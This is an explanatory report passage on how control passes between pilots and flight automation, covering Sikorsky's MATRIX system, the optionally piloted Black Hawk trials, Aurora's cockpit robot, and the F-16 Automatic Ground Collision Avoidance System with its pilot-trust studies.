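This works only if pilots choose a sensible setting and remember which one they chose. A confident pilot who wants no interference may choose the lowest setting and later fly into the ground without the protection that could have prevented the crash. If Sikorsky keeps some protection on at every setting, the pilot does not fully control the level of automation.

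The override has the same difficulty. If the pilot's input always takes priority, MATRIX could not have stopped a copilot from holding the nose up as on Flight 447. If the computer takes priority near the limits, a false sensor reading could cause it to block a correct input. The public accounts describe both rules but not when each applies, and a crew would need to know this to predict what MATRIX will do.

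### Dual concurrence

Sikorsky's rule is clearer for critical systems. MATRIX may diagnose a malfunction and propose an emergency procedure, but the pilot in command has the final say before anything critical shuts down. The Rotor & Wing article calls this "dual concurrence" and compares it to the relationship between a captain and a copilot. On a twin-engine helicopter, for instance, the computer might conclude that the left engine has failed and propose shutting it down. It would then wait for the pilot to agree, because shutting down the wrong engine could leave the aircraft with no power.

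This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. How well it protects against a wrong diagnosis depends on how well the pilot checks the computer's proposal. Two human pilots can each look at the engine instruments and then compare their conclusions, but a pilot who sees the computer's answer first may accept it because of automation bias. The display should therefore show the readings behind the proposal, and the pilot needs enough time to look at them.

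On NASA's flights, when the route-planning software found a conflict with other traffic, it offered the pilot new routes to accept with one press. Pilots rated their workload at about 4 on a ten-point scale when they had 40 seconds to choose, 4.4 when they had 20, and at least 6 on average when they had 15. There were too few trials for a statistical test, but the trend is what one would expect.

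If a helicopter loses all engine power, the pilot must lower the collective almost immediately so that the air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. This is called autorotation, and it lets the aircraft glide to a landing. MATRIX could calculate the best landing site several times a second and lower the collective itself. It could even complete the landing if the pilot is incapacitated, which Sikorsky has tested in simulation. MATRIX waits for permission to shut down an engine, which is sensible because waiting is usually safer in that case. After a total loss of power, it would have to act without permission because waiting would be fatal.

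Dual concurrence also needs a pilot who can answer. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes an air-taxi assistant that switches from an unreliable sensor to a reliable one if the pilot does not respond within five seconds. A pilot can presumably reverse a sensor change, so silence is acceptable as consent there, but it would be a much worse basis for shutting down an engine. With nobody aboard, MATRIX must either decide alone or ask someone on the ground, and the comparison with a captain and copilot no longer fits.

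### One failure in a billion hours

Sikorsky wants MATRIX to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours, the standard for the flight controls of crewed aircraft. Cherepinsky told Breaking Defense that this is "the same probability as the wing falling off". Regulators let traditional autopilots fail much more often because they assume a competent pilot will take over. If MATRIX meets the target, pilots would face fewer unexpected handovers than with a traditional autopilot.

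A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no flight-test program can demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that *r* is below one in a billion, Sikorsky would need about three billion hours without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *When Autonomy Flies the Mission* (2026) reports a total of more than 1,000 hours so far. Even if there were no failures in 1,000 hours, Sikorsky could claim with the same confidence only that the rate is below about three failures per 1,000 hours.

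The company's initial goal for whole aircraft was more modest. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Unveils MATRIX Technology to Advance VTOL Autonomy* (2013) gives the loss rate of uncrewed aircraft as about one per 1,000 flight hours and the company's goal as one per 100,000. That goal is 10,000 times looser than one in a billion, though it counts aircraft lost for any reason.

Engineers have to establish the rate largely by analyzing the design, because flying cannot prove it. Baccheschi and colleagues report that Sikorsky designed MATRIX to Level A of DO-178C, the most demanding level of the main standard for aircraft software. Level A requires developers to trace the code to written requirements and test it thoroughly. Sikorsky therefore chose what Cherepinsky calls deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. "Machine learning cannot be verified and certified,"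 he said in 2017, though his team had tried some deep-learning programs in its flying laboratory.

A neural network's behavior comes from examples instead of written rules, so an engineer cannot easily explain it or show what the network will do with an untested input. "Deterministic" is a slightly misleading name for the difference, because a trained neural network can also give the same output every time for the same input.

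Determinism also does not make software correct. The rule that silenced Flight 447's stall warning below 60 knots worked exactly as designed. On the Sikorsky helicopters, NASA's software constantly adjusted the speed to keep to a tight schedule in changing winds. A helicopter changes speed by tilting its nose, so the nose began to swing up and down by five or six degrees about every five seconds. The crews usually tolerated this, but in a few cases they disconnected the automation. The team had seen the same oscillation in the simulator and still could not fully remove it.

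Sikorsky's position on machine learning seems to have narrowed slightly but not changed in substance. In his clearest later statement, to AIN in March 2022, Cherepinsky said that MATRIX does not rely on machine learning for critical flight decisions, those in which a failure "would mean that something terrible would happen". That leaves room for machine learning in other tasks, perhaps recognizing a boat during a search. In 2026 Lockheed Martin said only that the system plans a flight "using sensors and algorithms", which could describe software with or without machine learning. There is no public sign that Sikorsky has put machine learning in charge of the flight controls, and European regulators are still working out how to certify it.

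The design does allow less proven software to run on the aircraft. NASA's programs met a much lower development standard than MATRIX, which acted as a protective layer around them. If their commands reached one of MATRIX's design limits, the aircraft reverted to Sikorsky's own flight-control software. DARPA has similarly invited other companies to run applications with MATRIX, including one for fighting wildfires, as DARPA's *ALIAS Missionized Autonomy for Emergency Services* describes. A machine-learning program could in principle run this way too.

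But a protective layer cannot catch every mistake, because a wrong command may be well within the limits. In one automatic approach, NASA's software was supposed to level the helicopter off at 30 feet. A mix-up between two ways of measuring altitude made the software's altitude value too high, so the helicopter did not level off where the team expected. The crew, who could quickly revert to manual control, corrected the error. If nobody had been watching, the helicopter might have continued an otherwise normal descent too far.

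### Aurora's robot in the copilot's seat

Aurora Flight Sciences took DARPA's request for a removable kit more literally. DARPA (2014) had said that systems "generally confined to the cockpit" would be easier to move between aircraft. Aurora therefore built a robot that uses the cockpit much as a person does. A camera reads the instruments, and an arm turns dials, flips switches and moves the throttles. Duke University's *Task Allocation for ALIAS (Automated Labor In-Cockpit Automation System)* calls it an "R2D2-style robotic copilot" and describes research on how to divide tasks between it and the pilot.

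Aurora's robot takes the copilot's place and accepts commands by tablet or voice. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Siri, Land the Plane*, the version for a Boeing 737 simulator weighed 44 pounds, and the heaviest, for a Cessna Caravan, weighed 250. DARPA wanted Aurora to be able to adapt the robot to a new type of aircraft within 30 days. After that, fitting it to another aircraft with an identical cockpit would take less than a day. MATRIX needs servos or a fly-by-wire conversion, which is a much bigger job than installing the robot.

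A pilot can also see what Aurora's robot is doing. When the arm reaches for a switch, the pilot has a moment to object, and a camera on the arm then checks that the setting is correct. MATRIX can change the controls with no such visible gesture, so its displays have to supply the information. The robot therefore has an advantage in observability, a term from coactive design. Its slowness also helps a little, though Aurora's program manager said the arm moved slowly in the 737 demonstration because the team was being cautious, and that it could go much faster.

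The robot is portable, but it depends on the aircraft's existing systems. Unmanned Systems Technology reports that it landed in the 737 simulator by operating the aircraft's automatic landing system. If an autopilot disconnected because of false airspeeds, a camera reading the same displays would pick up the same false numbers. The robot can hold a yoke or press a button, but it cannot filter a pilot's inputs before they reach the control surfaces. MATRIX has its own sensors and a direct connection to the controls, so it can do more in an emergency, but also more harm if it is wrong. DARPA took Sikorsky's version through the program's third and final phase.

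### One flight with three changes of role

A Black Hawk with one pilot aboard might carry medicine to a mountain clinic. The pilot would mark the clinic on the tablet, set a minimum height, check the proposed route and press "execute". MATRIX would then take off and fly the helicopter while the pilot talked to the clinic by radio.

The first transfer of control happens near the clinic. The laser scanner has found a flat landing spot, but the pilot sees children running toward it, takes hold of the controls and turns away. This transfer is easy because the pilot started it, knows the reason for it and is already looking outside, and because the computer releases control at once.

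A few seconds later the pilot lets go to answer the radio, and MATRIX re-engages. If it holds the latest heading, the helicopter flies on past the clinic. If it continues the mission, it turns back toward the spot the pilot just rejected, because the pilot's control input gave it no information about the children. MATRIX may detect the children with its laser scanner and choose another spot, but the pilot shouldn't have to count on that. A short message such as "resuming landing at clinic" would help, and so would a rule that a rejected landing spot stays rejected until the pilot selects it again.

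The third change comes on the way home, when a fault affects the automation while the pilot is writing a report. If MATRIX behaves as the research helicopters did, it may disconnect, and the pilot must put down the report and fly. If it behaves as Cherepinsky described, it keeps the aircraft level, identifies the failure for the pilot and hands over control only once the pilot has taken hold of the controls and is flying steadily. To keep flying until then, it needs spare sensors, computers and actuators that the same fault cannot disable.

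## The optionally piloted Black Hawk in flight trials

Sikorsky and DARPA have been demonstrating MATRIX to the US military since 2018, first with an Army pilot in command and later with nobody aboard. The flights are good evidence that the computer can fly a helicopter through a whole mission. They are much weaker evidence about passing control between pilot and computer, because the published accounts don't describe the computer returning control to a pilot in flight.

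The last row of the table covers a rival system from another company.

| Trial | Who commanded | Who was aboard | What the aircraft did | Change of role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Eustis, Virginia, October 2018 | Army pilots, some aboard and some on the ground | An Army pilot, at least part of the time | Flew low, chose landing zones, avoided wires | Pilot changed the computer's instructions |
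| Fort Campbell, Kentucky, February 2022 | The computer | Nobody | Flew for 30 minutes around simulated buildings | Pilots to computer, on the ground |
| Yuma, Arizona, October 2022 | The computer, then a ground operator | Nobody | Delivered cargo and picked up a dummy casualty | Ground operator took command in flight |
| Connecticut, October 2024 | A company executive in Washington | Safety pilots | Took off, hovered, flew a circuit, landed | None described |
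| Northern Strike, Michigan, August 2025 | Soldiers with a tablet | A safety pilot, and soldiers on some flights | Carried cargo, flew for parachute drops, rehearsed a medical evacuation | None described in flight |
| Two-helicopter flight, reported April 2026 | An operator on the ground | Not stated | Flew side by side | None described |
| RUC-60, Tennessee, November 2026 | Operators at ground stations | Two safety pilots | Avoided obstacles, assessed landing sites | Operators changed the mission in flight |

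### An Army pilot at Fort Eustis

The helicopter at Fort Eustis was SARA, Sikorsky's modified S-76B, because MATRIX had not yet flown on a Black Hawk. According to TWZ's *Army Chopper Pilots Fly With Digital Co-Pilot That Could Revolutionize Flight*, only Sikorsky's test pilots had flown SARA before the demonstration on October 17, 2018.

Lt. Col. Carl Ott, who ran flight testing for an Army aviation research directorate, commanded the helicopter for about an hour. He had rehearsed the mission in a simulator and first used the tablet three days earlier, DARPA reported. On its landing approach, the helicopter adjusted its path to avoid a vehicle, and later it hovered motionless for several minutes. Graham Drozeski, who then managed the program, said he wanted "the pilot's eyes and mind on the fight rather than holding an altitude".

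This trial came closest to the original aim of helping a pilot. Ott stayed in charge and could revise the plan while the computer flew. But a chief of flight test is an unusually well-prepared user, and a busy hour in front of spectators shows little about whether a pilot would stay attentive on a dull flight.

Pilots on the ground also operated SARA "at different times" from those aboard, according to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Army Pilots Fly Autonomous Sikorsky Helicopter in First-of-its-Kind Demonstration* (2018). The company doesn't explain whether control passed between cockpit and ground during a flight, which would have tested a transfer, or only between flights.

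### Fort Campbell: a switch on the runway

Sikorsky began flying its own optionally piloted Black Hawk in 2019. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Fly OPV Black Hawk With Supervised Autonomy* describes a later test in which an operator used a tablet to command a takeoff, a landing and two maneuvers around simulated obstacles. The first flight with nobody aboard was on February 5, 2022, and another followed two days later, according to DARPA's *ALIAS equipped Black Hawk helicopter completes first uninhabited flight* (2022).

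In Lockheed Martin's account, a pilot moved a cockpit switch from two, the number of pilots aboard, to zero while the helicopter was on the runway, then got out and walked away. The computer ran the preflight checklist, started the engines and took off. Half an hour later the helicopter landed and shut itself down. The two pilots climbed back in, returned the switch to two and taxied away.

The pilots therefore gave up control before the engines were running. If the computer had not been ready, the helicopter would probably have stayed on the runway. A transfer in the air is harder because either the pilots or the computer must keep flying the aircraft throughout. The Fort Campbell flight did not include one, although its lead test pilot, Benjamin Williamson, promised that crews would be able to switch control mid-mission.

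Onboard software simulated the buildings that the helicopter avoided, so the flight tested how well MATRIX planned around obstacles but not how well it detected real ones. DARPA (2026) adds that the system responded to simulated failures but does not name them. MATRIX had nobody to hand control to, so it had to handle those failures itself. An aircraft that can do this reliably has less need to hand a pilot a sudden emergency, and that may be the trial's most useful result for crewed flight.

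### Yuma: a new commander in mid-flight

The best example of a change of role in flight came eight months later at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Demonstrate Future Battlefield Logistics Missions with Autonomous Utility Helicopter* (2022) describes three flights totaling 2.4 hours with nobody aboard. On one, the Black Hawk carried 400 units of real and simulated blood 83 miles, descending to 200 feet to hide behind valley walls.

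On another flight, the Black Hawk carried a 2,600-pound load on a 40-foot sling. As it approached the landing site, a ground operator with a radio and a tablet took control, in a scenario where someone had to deal with a nearby threat. The operator had the helicopter release its load, land at a different spot to collect a manikin on a stretcher, and fly to a field hospital.

The operator took over the decisions about where to go and what to do, while the computer kept moving the controls. This transfer was much easier than the one on Air France 447 because the operator could read the tablet while the computer flew, and did not have to feel how the aircraft was flying or correct it within seconds. An operator at the landing site may also know more about the threat than the computer does. But success at Yuma is little evidence that a person could take the flight controls safely, because the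 operator never did.

In Igor Cherepinsky's description of the exercise, the helicopter again switched from piloted to unpiloted operation on the ground. He said that pilots fly the helicopter, "then land the aircraft and simply flip a switch".

### A tablet 300 miles away

In October 2024 Stephanie Hill, who ran Lockheed Martin's helicopter division and was not a pilot, commanded the Black Hawk in Connecticut from an Army conference in Washington, about 300 miles away. Lockheed Martin's *Command an Autonomous Black Hawk Helicopter from 300 Miles Away* (2024) reports that the helicopter flew without input from the safety pilots in its cockpit.

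The distance is less impressive than it sounds because Hill gave orders such as "take off" and "hover", which can arrive a second late without much harm, unlike corrections to the controls. The demonstration showed that somebody without flying skills can send the aircraft on a simple trip. If something had gone wrong, Hill could not have dealt with it, but two people on board could have.

### Northern Strike: an hour's training and a safety pilot

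Lockheed Martin flew its optionally piloted Black Hawk at Northern Strike, a military exercise in Michigan, in August 2025. A National Guard sergeant first class who was not an aviator learned to use the control tablet in under an hour, then planned and ran missions. From a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron, he ordered a supply delivery from 70 nautical miles away. He then had the helicopter fly circuits over the lake while soldiers in the cabin dropped two loads by parachute.

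According to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025), the helicopter also hovered while soldiers on the ground attached a 2,900-pound water tank, and it picked up rocket-launcher tubes in a similar way six times. Finally, a soldier riding inside commanded a practice medical evacuation, in which the patient moved to an ordinary Black Hawk parked tail to tail with it.

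A safety pilot was aboard on every flight. TWZ's *Pilot-Optional UH-60 Black Hawk Put To The Test* reports this based on interviews with two Sikorsky managers, and includes a photograph of the helicopter with the safety pilot in the cockpit and another person in the cabin. The exercise took place in civilian-managed airspace, where federal rules restrict uncrewed flights. Other reports differ on whether a pilot was in the cockpit. AviationNews.eu's *U.S. Soldier Commands Autonomous Black Hawk in Historic Military Exercise* said there was none, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Soldier Takes Control of Autonomous Black Hawk During Northern Strike 25-2* (2025) called it unclear.

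Murray, in *Regular soldier flies remote-control Black Hawk chopper*, also mentions a standby pilot. *Pilot-optional UH-60 Black Hawk tested at U.S. military exercise* (2025), in the US Northern Command publication The Watch, does too, but it quotes TWZ elsewhere and may have relied on it here. The confusion probably began with Lockheed Martin's press release, which never mentions a safety pilot and describes the aircraft as "fully under the control of an actual warfighter".

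The safety pilot's presence limits what we can conclude from the sergeant's short training. An hour was enough to learn how to command the helicopter, but it could hardly have been enough to learn how to handle a bad sensor reading or an engine failure. At Northern Strike, the safety pilot was there for that. The company says that soldiers attached the water tank "without pilot intervention", but it does not say this about the whole exercise.

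Ramsey Bentley of Sikorsky told TWZ that the aircraft "really takes an operator, not a pilot". His best argument is the sling load. Pilots need years to learn to hover over a hook-up point they can't see, and they usually rely on guidance from a crew chief leaning out of the helicopter. With MATRIX, the operator asks for a 10-foot hover and the computer holds it, while the operator watches from outside with a better view than a pilot would have.

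Bentley also expects one operator to load and launch the helicopter and another to take command at its destination. TWZ reports that the helicopter can already follow instructions from several people at different points in a flight. Human pilots confirm an exchange of control aloud. The accounts of Northern Strike don't describe an equivalent step for tablet operators, or whose order takes precedence if two of them disagree. If the new operator has a tablet but the old one still has authority, each may think the other is directing the aircraft.

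About a month later, in a demonstration for the Marine Corps, a team on the ground used a tablet to command both SARA and the Black Hawk, which was eight miles away. In California that April, a company called Rain had added its own software between the people giving commands and MATRIX. People chose an area to search for a wildfire, Rain's software located the fire and planned an approach, MATRIX flew it, and Rain's software then triggered the water drop. Before correcting a bad decision, a pilot supervising that arrangement would need to know which of the two programs had made it.

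### The Army gets its own aircraft

The Army received the H-60Mx at Fort Eustis on March 19, 2026, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Army Receives DARPA’s Optionally Piloted H-60Mx Black Hawk* (2026). The aircraft is a newer model than Sikorsky's research Black Hawk, but it also combines fly-by-wire controls with MATRIX. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration Of MATRIX Autonomy Suite On U.S. Army’s UH‑60MX* (2026) describes it as the first optionally piloted Black Hawk in the Army's fleet.

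Army ownership matters because test pilots who don't work for Sikorsky can now decide what to test. Lockheed Martin's *DARPA Taps Sikorsky to Add Autonomy to U.S. Army-Owned Black Hawk Helicopter* (2024) described planned tests ranging "from single pilot operation to fully uninhabited flight". A safe return of control matters most in single-pilot operation, since there is no second pilot to help. But the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026) focuses more on how well people can control the helicopter from the ground and how it performs by itself.

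The H-60Mx is also the main test aircraft for the Army's Strategic Autonomy Flight Enabler (SAFE) program, which is meant to produce an autonomy kit that the Army could install on its hundreds of Black Hawks and build into future aircraft. Brig. Gen. David Phillips, an Army acquisition official, told Defense Daily in April (*Army’s Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75*) that engineers would use the H-60Mx to work on sensors and on the connection between the autonomy software and the flight controls. The Army also intends to apply the lessons to the MV-75, a tiltrotor it is buying.

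Later that month, Lockheed Martin announced that two Black Hawks had recently flown side by side under full autonomy. C4Defence's *MATRIX System passes the Autonomy Threshold in Black Hawk Formation* (2026) reports that the flight used the H-60Mx, and its photo caption describes an operator on the ground with a tablet. Neither account specifies how far apart the helicopters flew, how long the flight lasted, or whether safety pilots were aboard. Flying in formation leaves less time to react than flying alone, so a pilot taking over would have even less margin for error in the first control input. The announcement does not describe a takeover, and the spring's other reports on the H-60Mx describe planned tests but give no results.

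### A rival Black Hawk directed from the ground

Near Earth Autonomy, a Pittsburgh company, is developing a different kit for the UH-60L, an older Black Hawk that the Army is retiring. The Army gave the company a $15 million contract in April 2025. HeliOps' *Near Earth and Honeywell Selected for Autonomous Black Hawk* describes a kit that would let the helicopter fly without a crew, a remote pilot or a continuous data link. Near Earth calls its converted helicopter the RUC-60.

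On November 19, 2026, operators at ground stations in Tennessee planned and launched several flights. AIN's *Near Earth Autonomy's RUC-60 Black Hawk Avoids Obstacles in Autonomous Test* (2026) reports that the RUC-60 followed the terrain at 300 feet, used a long-range laser scanner to change course around obstacles, and checked unprepared landing sites for slopes. Operators more than 45 nautical miles away ordered it to hold position. As at Yuma, the operators changed the computer's instructions while it kept flying the aircraft.

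Two safety pilots monitored the flights and talked to air traffic control. A Near Earth executive told AIN that they "did not need to intervene at all". Because Near Earth disclosed who was aboard and whether they had to act, its test is easier to interpret than Northern Strike. The company does not expect to fly the RUC-60 without pilots until late 2027 or 2028, more than five years after Sikorsky did so with its Black Hawk.

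Near Earth counts 11,000 autonomous flights totaling 3,000 hours. Because those flights averaged about 16 minutes and were spread across 60 types of aircraft, the total is little evidence of how the RUC-60 would perform on long missions. The company's partners include Honeywell and Moog. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reports that more demonstrations will follow in 2027. In December, *Autonomous Black Hawk navigates, lands without assistance* (Sampson, 2026) described another step in the Army's effort to convert UH-60Ls.

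### Helping pilots or replacing them

The demonstrations have moved toward flying without pilots. In 2018 DARPA wanted to free a pilot to concentrate on the mission. By 2025 Sikorsky was advertising that the helicopter's operator did not have to be a pilot. That October it unveiled the U-Hawk, a converted UH-60L with cargo doors and a loading ramp in place of the cockpit, giving it 25% more cargo space. Army Recognition's *Non-pilot U.S. Army sergeant flies autonomous Black Hawk helicopter in real-world operation* describes a deliberate progression from assisting the crew, to making it optional, to removing the cockpit.

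An optionally piloted helicopter still has to meet the requirements for carrying a crew, which Sikorsky has said adds expense. Removing the cockpit avoids that expense, along with the problem of returning control to an inattentive pilot. But it also leaves no pilot aboard to take over when the computer is wrong, and a ground operator who can only choose destinations can't do that job.

The Army's plans for its newer helicopters are less clear. It intends to keep the UH-60M flying well beyond 2050, and in December 2025 it asked companies how to add autonomy and other new equipment to the existing fleet, DVIDS reported. It had already awarded Sikorsky $43 million for engineering work on Black Hawk upgrades, according to Aviation Today's *Army Accepts First Optionally-Piloted Black Hawk, Will Inform Scaling Autonomy*. Rich Benton, who runs Sikorsky, told Defense Daily that he doesn't necessarily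 see "a world where all Black Hawks are flying autonomously", though he expects autonomous aircraft to take over some missions within ten years.

The Army may end up using its older and newer Black Hawks differently. The U-Hawk and the RUC-60 are both old UH-60Ls converted into cargo aircraft, which could fly into dangerous places without a crew. The newer M-model could keep its pilots and use the same technology to help them. If so, the Army will still need to transfer control well between pilots and automation, even if its most publicized flights don't involve such transfers.

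In 2023 the Mitre Corporation, which runs federally funded research centers, gave the Army a strong case for keeping pilots. It studied the crew of a planned scout helicopter, the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, using development documents, academic research, Army data and interviews with air cavalry. According to C4ISRNet, the study concluded that full autonomy would fail to perform more than three-quarters of the studied tasks faithfully by 2030. For 2040, it still listed at least 10 high-risk and 18 medium-risk obstacles to flying without a pilot.

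The automation's main weaknesses were perception, decision-making and working out what others intend. A scout has to recognize what its commander would want to know, including things nobody thought to ask. John Wurts, a Mitre engineer, said a human crew brings "tactical curiosity" to that work and can adapt to what an enemy does.

The Army later canceled the scout helicopter and planned to spend some of the helicopter's budget on Black Hawk upgrades (Judson, 2024, *Army to fund Black Hawk upgrades using budget from canceled helicopter*). The cancellation does not refute the study. Carrying a water tank to a known place requires much less judgment than searching for an enemy, and the MATRIX demonstrations have mostly involved cargo. The study also allowed for human input from outside the aircraft.

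Mitre's dates deserve less confidence now, because AI has advanced quickly since early 2023 and some of the perception tasks it judged out of reach for 2030 may be achievable by then. The Black Hawk trials don't show whether they are, because the published descriptions include no reconnaissance mission in which the computer had to decide what was worth reporting.

### Plenty of flight hours and no takeover times

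Most of the evidence on MATRIX comes from Lockheed Martin, which sells it; DARPA, which paid for much of its development; and the Army, which may buy more of it. Much of the press coverage repeats their statements. These statements are probably reliable about what the helicopters did, since many people watched, but they are less reliable about how much help the helicopters needed. The Northern Strike press release, for example, doesn't mention the safety pilot.

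Lockheed Martin reports more than 1,000 flight hours, 500 demonstrations and 100 trained operators. These figures show experience with the system, but they don't measure what happens when people and computers change roles.

- **Takeover time.** The accounts of these trials give no figure for how long a pilot took to resume control or to make a correct first input.
- **Errors.** They give no rate of wrong commands or mistaken landing-site choices. Near Earth's report that its safety pilots never intervened is the closest thing to one, but it covers a single exercise.
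- **Workload.** Lockheed Martin and the Army both say that MATRIX reduces it, without ratings to compare flights with and without the system. NASA did publish workload ratings from Sikorsky's helicopters, but for pilots choosing routes with NASA's own software.
- **Attention.** The accounts don't report how often a pilot or ground operator checked what the computer was doing, or how soon either noticed a fault. NASA recorded eye movements on its flights, but for later study.

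Sikorsky could collect some of these numbers in its existing simulator. In a demonstration for the Marine Corps, military pilots used it to fly missions by hand with MATRIX as co-pilot, change their routes during the flight, and land in blowing dust. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps* (2025) describes what the pilots tried but not how well they did. Sikorsky could also have MATRIX fly the simulator for an hour while a pilot works on something else, then introduce a fault without warning and record how long the pilot takes to respond correctly.

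## Automation that takes control from the pilot

In the Black Hawk trials, people chose when to transfer control. Other systems take control without the pilot's approval, for anything from a few seconds to the rest of the flight. Designers build them for pilots who have passed out or are too disoriented to know they need help. But a system that takes control by mistake can endanger a crew that was flying safely.

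### Ten seconds near the ground

Many fighter pilots have died after crashing working aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain the blood from a pilot's head until the pilot passes out, or a pilot concentrating on a target can lose track of the ground. According to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

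Warnings did not solve the problem of aircraft flying into the ground. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that false alarms can make pilots distrust a warning, that pilots may misread it or get the recovery wrong, and that they cannot respond if they are unconscious. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore flies the recovery itself. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory worked on it for nearly three decades before it entered service on F-16s in 2014.

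While the pilot flies, the computer keeps predicting the aircraft's path and comparing it with terrain elevation data stored on board. The recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile, according to Thuloweit in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is certain to clear the ground. The pilot then gets control back.

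On May 5, 2016, a student pilot training in Arizona passed out in an 8.1 g turn at just over 17,000 feet. His F-16 dived at full power for about 20 seconds. According to AviationSafetyX Wiki's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the jet was at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, with its nose almost 55 degrees below the horizon, when the system took control.

At 652 knots, the aircraft covered about 1,100 feet per second. Multiplying by the sine of 55 degrees gives a descent rate of about 900 feet per second. If the ground had been at sea level, the aircraft would have hit it in about 8,760/900, or 9.7 seconds.

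The recovery had to start well before that, because an aircraft keeps descending while it pulls out of a dive. At a steady speed *v*, an aircraft pulling 5 g out of a 55-degree dive loses (*v*²/*g*) × ln[(5 − cos 55°)/(5 − 1)] of height, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared. The table includes an assumed 1.5 seconds for the aircraft to roll upright before the pull.

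| Part of the recovery | Time | Height lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling upright | 1.5 seconds | 1,350 feet |
| Pulling out at 5 g | 7.9 seconds | 3,800 feet |
| Total | 9.4 seconds | 5,150 feet |

In this example, the last chance to recover comes at 5,150 feet, 5.7 seconds before impact. At 8,760 feet, the aircraft is about four seconds away from that point.

The real margin was smaller, because the recorded altitude was probably measured from sea level and the ground would have been closer. Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue* reports that the computer assumed the engine would stay at full power and the pilot would stay unconscious. Both assumptions made it start the recovery higher than usual. The height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft going 10% faster loses 21% more height.

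The student woke to hear his instructor saying "recover" over the radio. He was confused for about a second, then saw the ground and pulled back, but the system had already begun the recovery. Two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada in 2020 also woke during the pull-up and helped. The system had acted at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that the pilots' own actions would have come too late (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*).

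By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave these figures while announcing that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s, NEWSru.co.il reported on December 2 in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force has confirmed several of the saves, but the total comes from the manufacturer. The US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

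### What the pilot can do during a recovery

Pilots insisted on having the final say over their aircraft, so the engineers who first tested the system let them override it at any time, but the tests changed the engineers' minds. The Dutch aerospace center NLR quotes Mark Skoog of NASA as saying that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet. That fits the example above, in which the aircraft drops 270 feet in that time.

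The engineers then locked out the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery but still let the pilot pull harder. A pilot who woke up during the recovery could therefore strengthen it by pulling back, but could not disrupt it by rolling the wrong way. To stop the recovery, the pilot had to press a paddle switch on the control stick or push the stick with 19 pounds of force.

A pilot who wrongly believes that the nose is too high might still push hard enough to cancel a recovery that is saving the aircraft. Pilots can also switch the system off, although the student's squadron had a checklist item to make sure it was on before takeoff.

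The recovery also deals with only one danger. It would not have helped on Air France 447, where the wing had stalled and the crew needed to lower the nose.

Automation can also leave the pilot flying and change only the dangerous inputs. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that does this by adjusting the g-force and roll rate commands sent to the flight controls. In tests on a modified F-16 in September 2024, the software passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. Because the pilot never stops flying, the software doesn't have to hand control back. But the pilot may not notice that the stick has stopped responding in the usual way, which was also a risk when Flight 447's controls changed mode.

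### How fighter pilots came to trust it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots cared most about false alarms. They did not want a computer to pull them out of a low pass they had under control.

The designers had dealt with this by measuring how late an automatic recovery must start for pilots not to mind it. In flight tests, pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The "nuisance budget" is the short time between that limit and the last moment at which a full-strength recovery would just clear the ground. A recovery that starts within this time avoids the ground without annoying the pilot.

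Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. Defining it by time worked better, because the same limit in seconds suited every aircraft. The recovery also had to be forceful, because a gentle pull must begin earlier, when an alert pilot may be just about to act.

The test pilots also liked that the system flew the same maneuver they would have flown themselves. It helped that they could see a recovery coming, because two arrow-shaped marks (chevrons) on the display in front of them move together as the danger grows.

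The chevrons could also encourage risk-taking. Because they show how much room is left, a pilot might use them to fly lower than before and rely on the computer to take control if needed. Lyons and colleagues warn that this would defeat the purpose of the system, which is designed for pilots who fly as they always have.

Test pilots know a system far better than ordinary users do, so the same group went on to study operational F-16 pilots. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews from the first year. Most pilots thought well of the system and trusted it about as much as it deserved. They kept a healthy skepticism, tended to blame faults on hardware, and considered the lives it had saved important. The interviews also suggested that the chevrons could change how pilots fly on operations. Both studies rely on what pilots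 said, but flight recordings would be better evidence of whether anyone has begun to fly lower.

### How many false takeovers are too many

Light aircraft also fly into the ground, often after the pilot has ignored or turned off a working terrain warning. The FAA-sponsored study *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes limits on how often an automatic system for these aircraft may go wrong.

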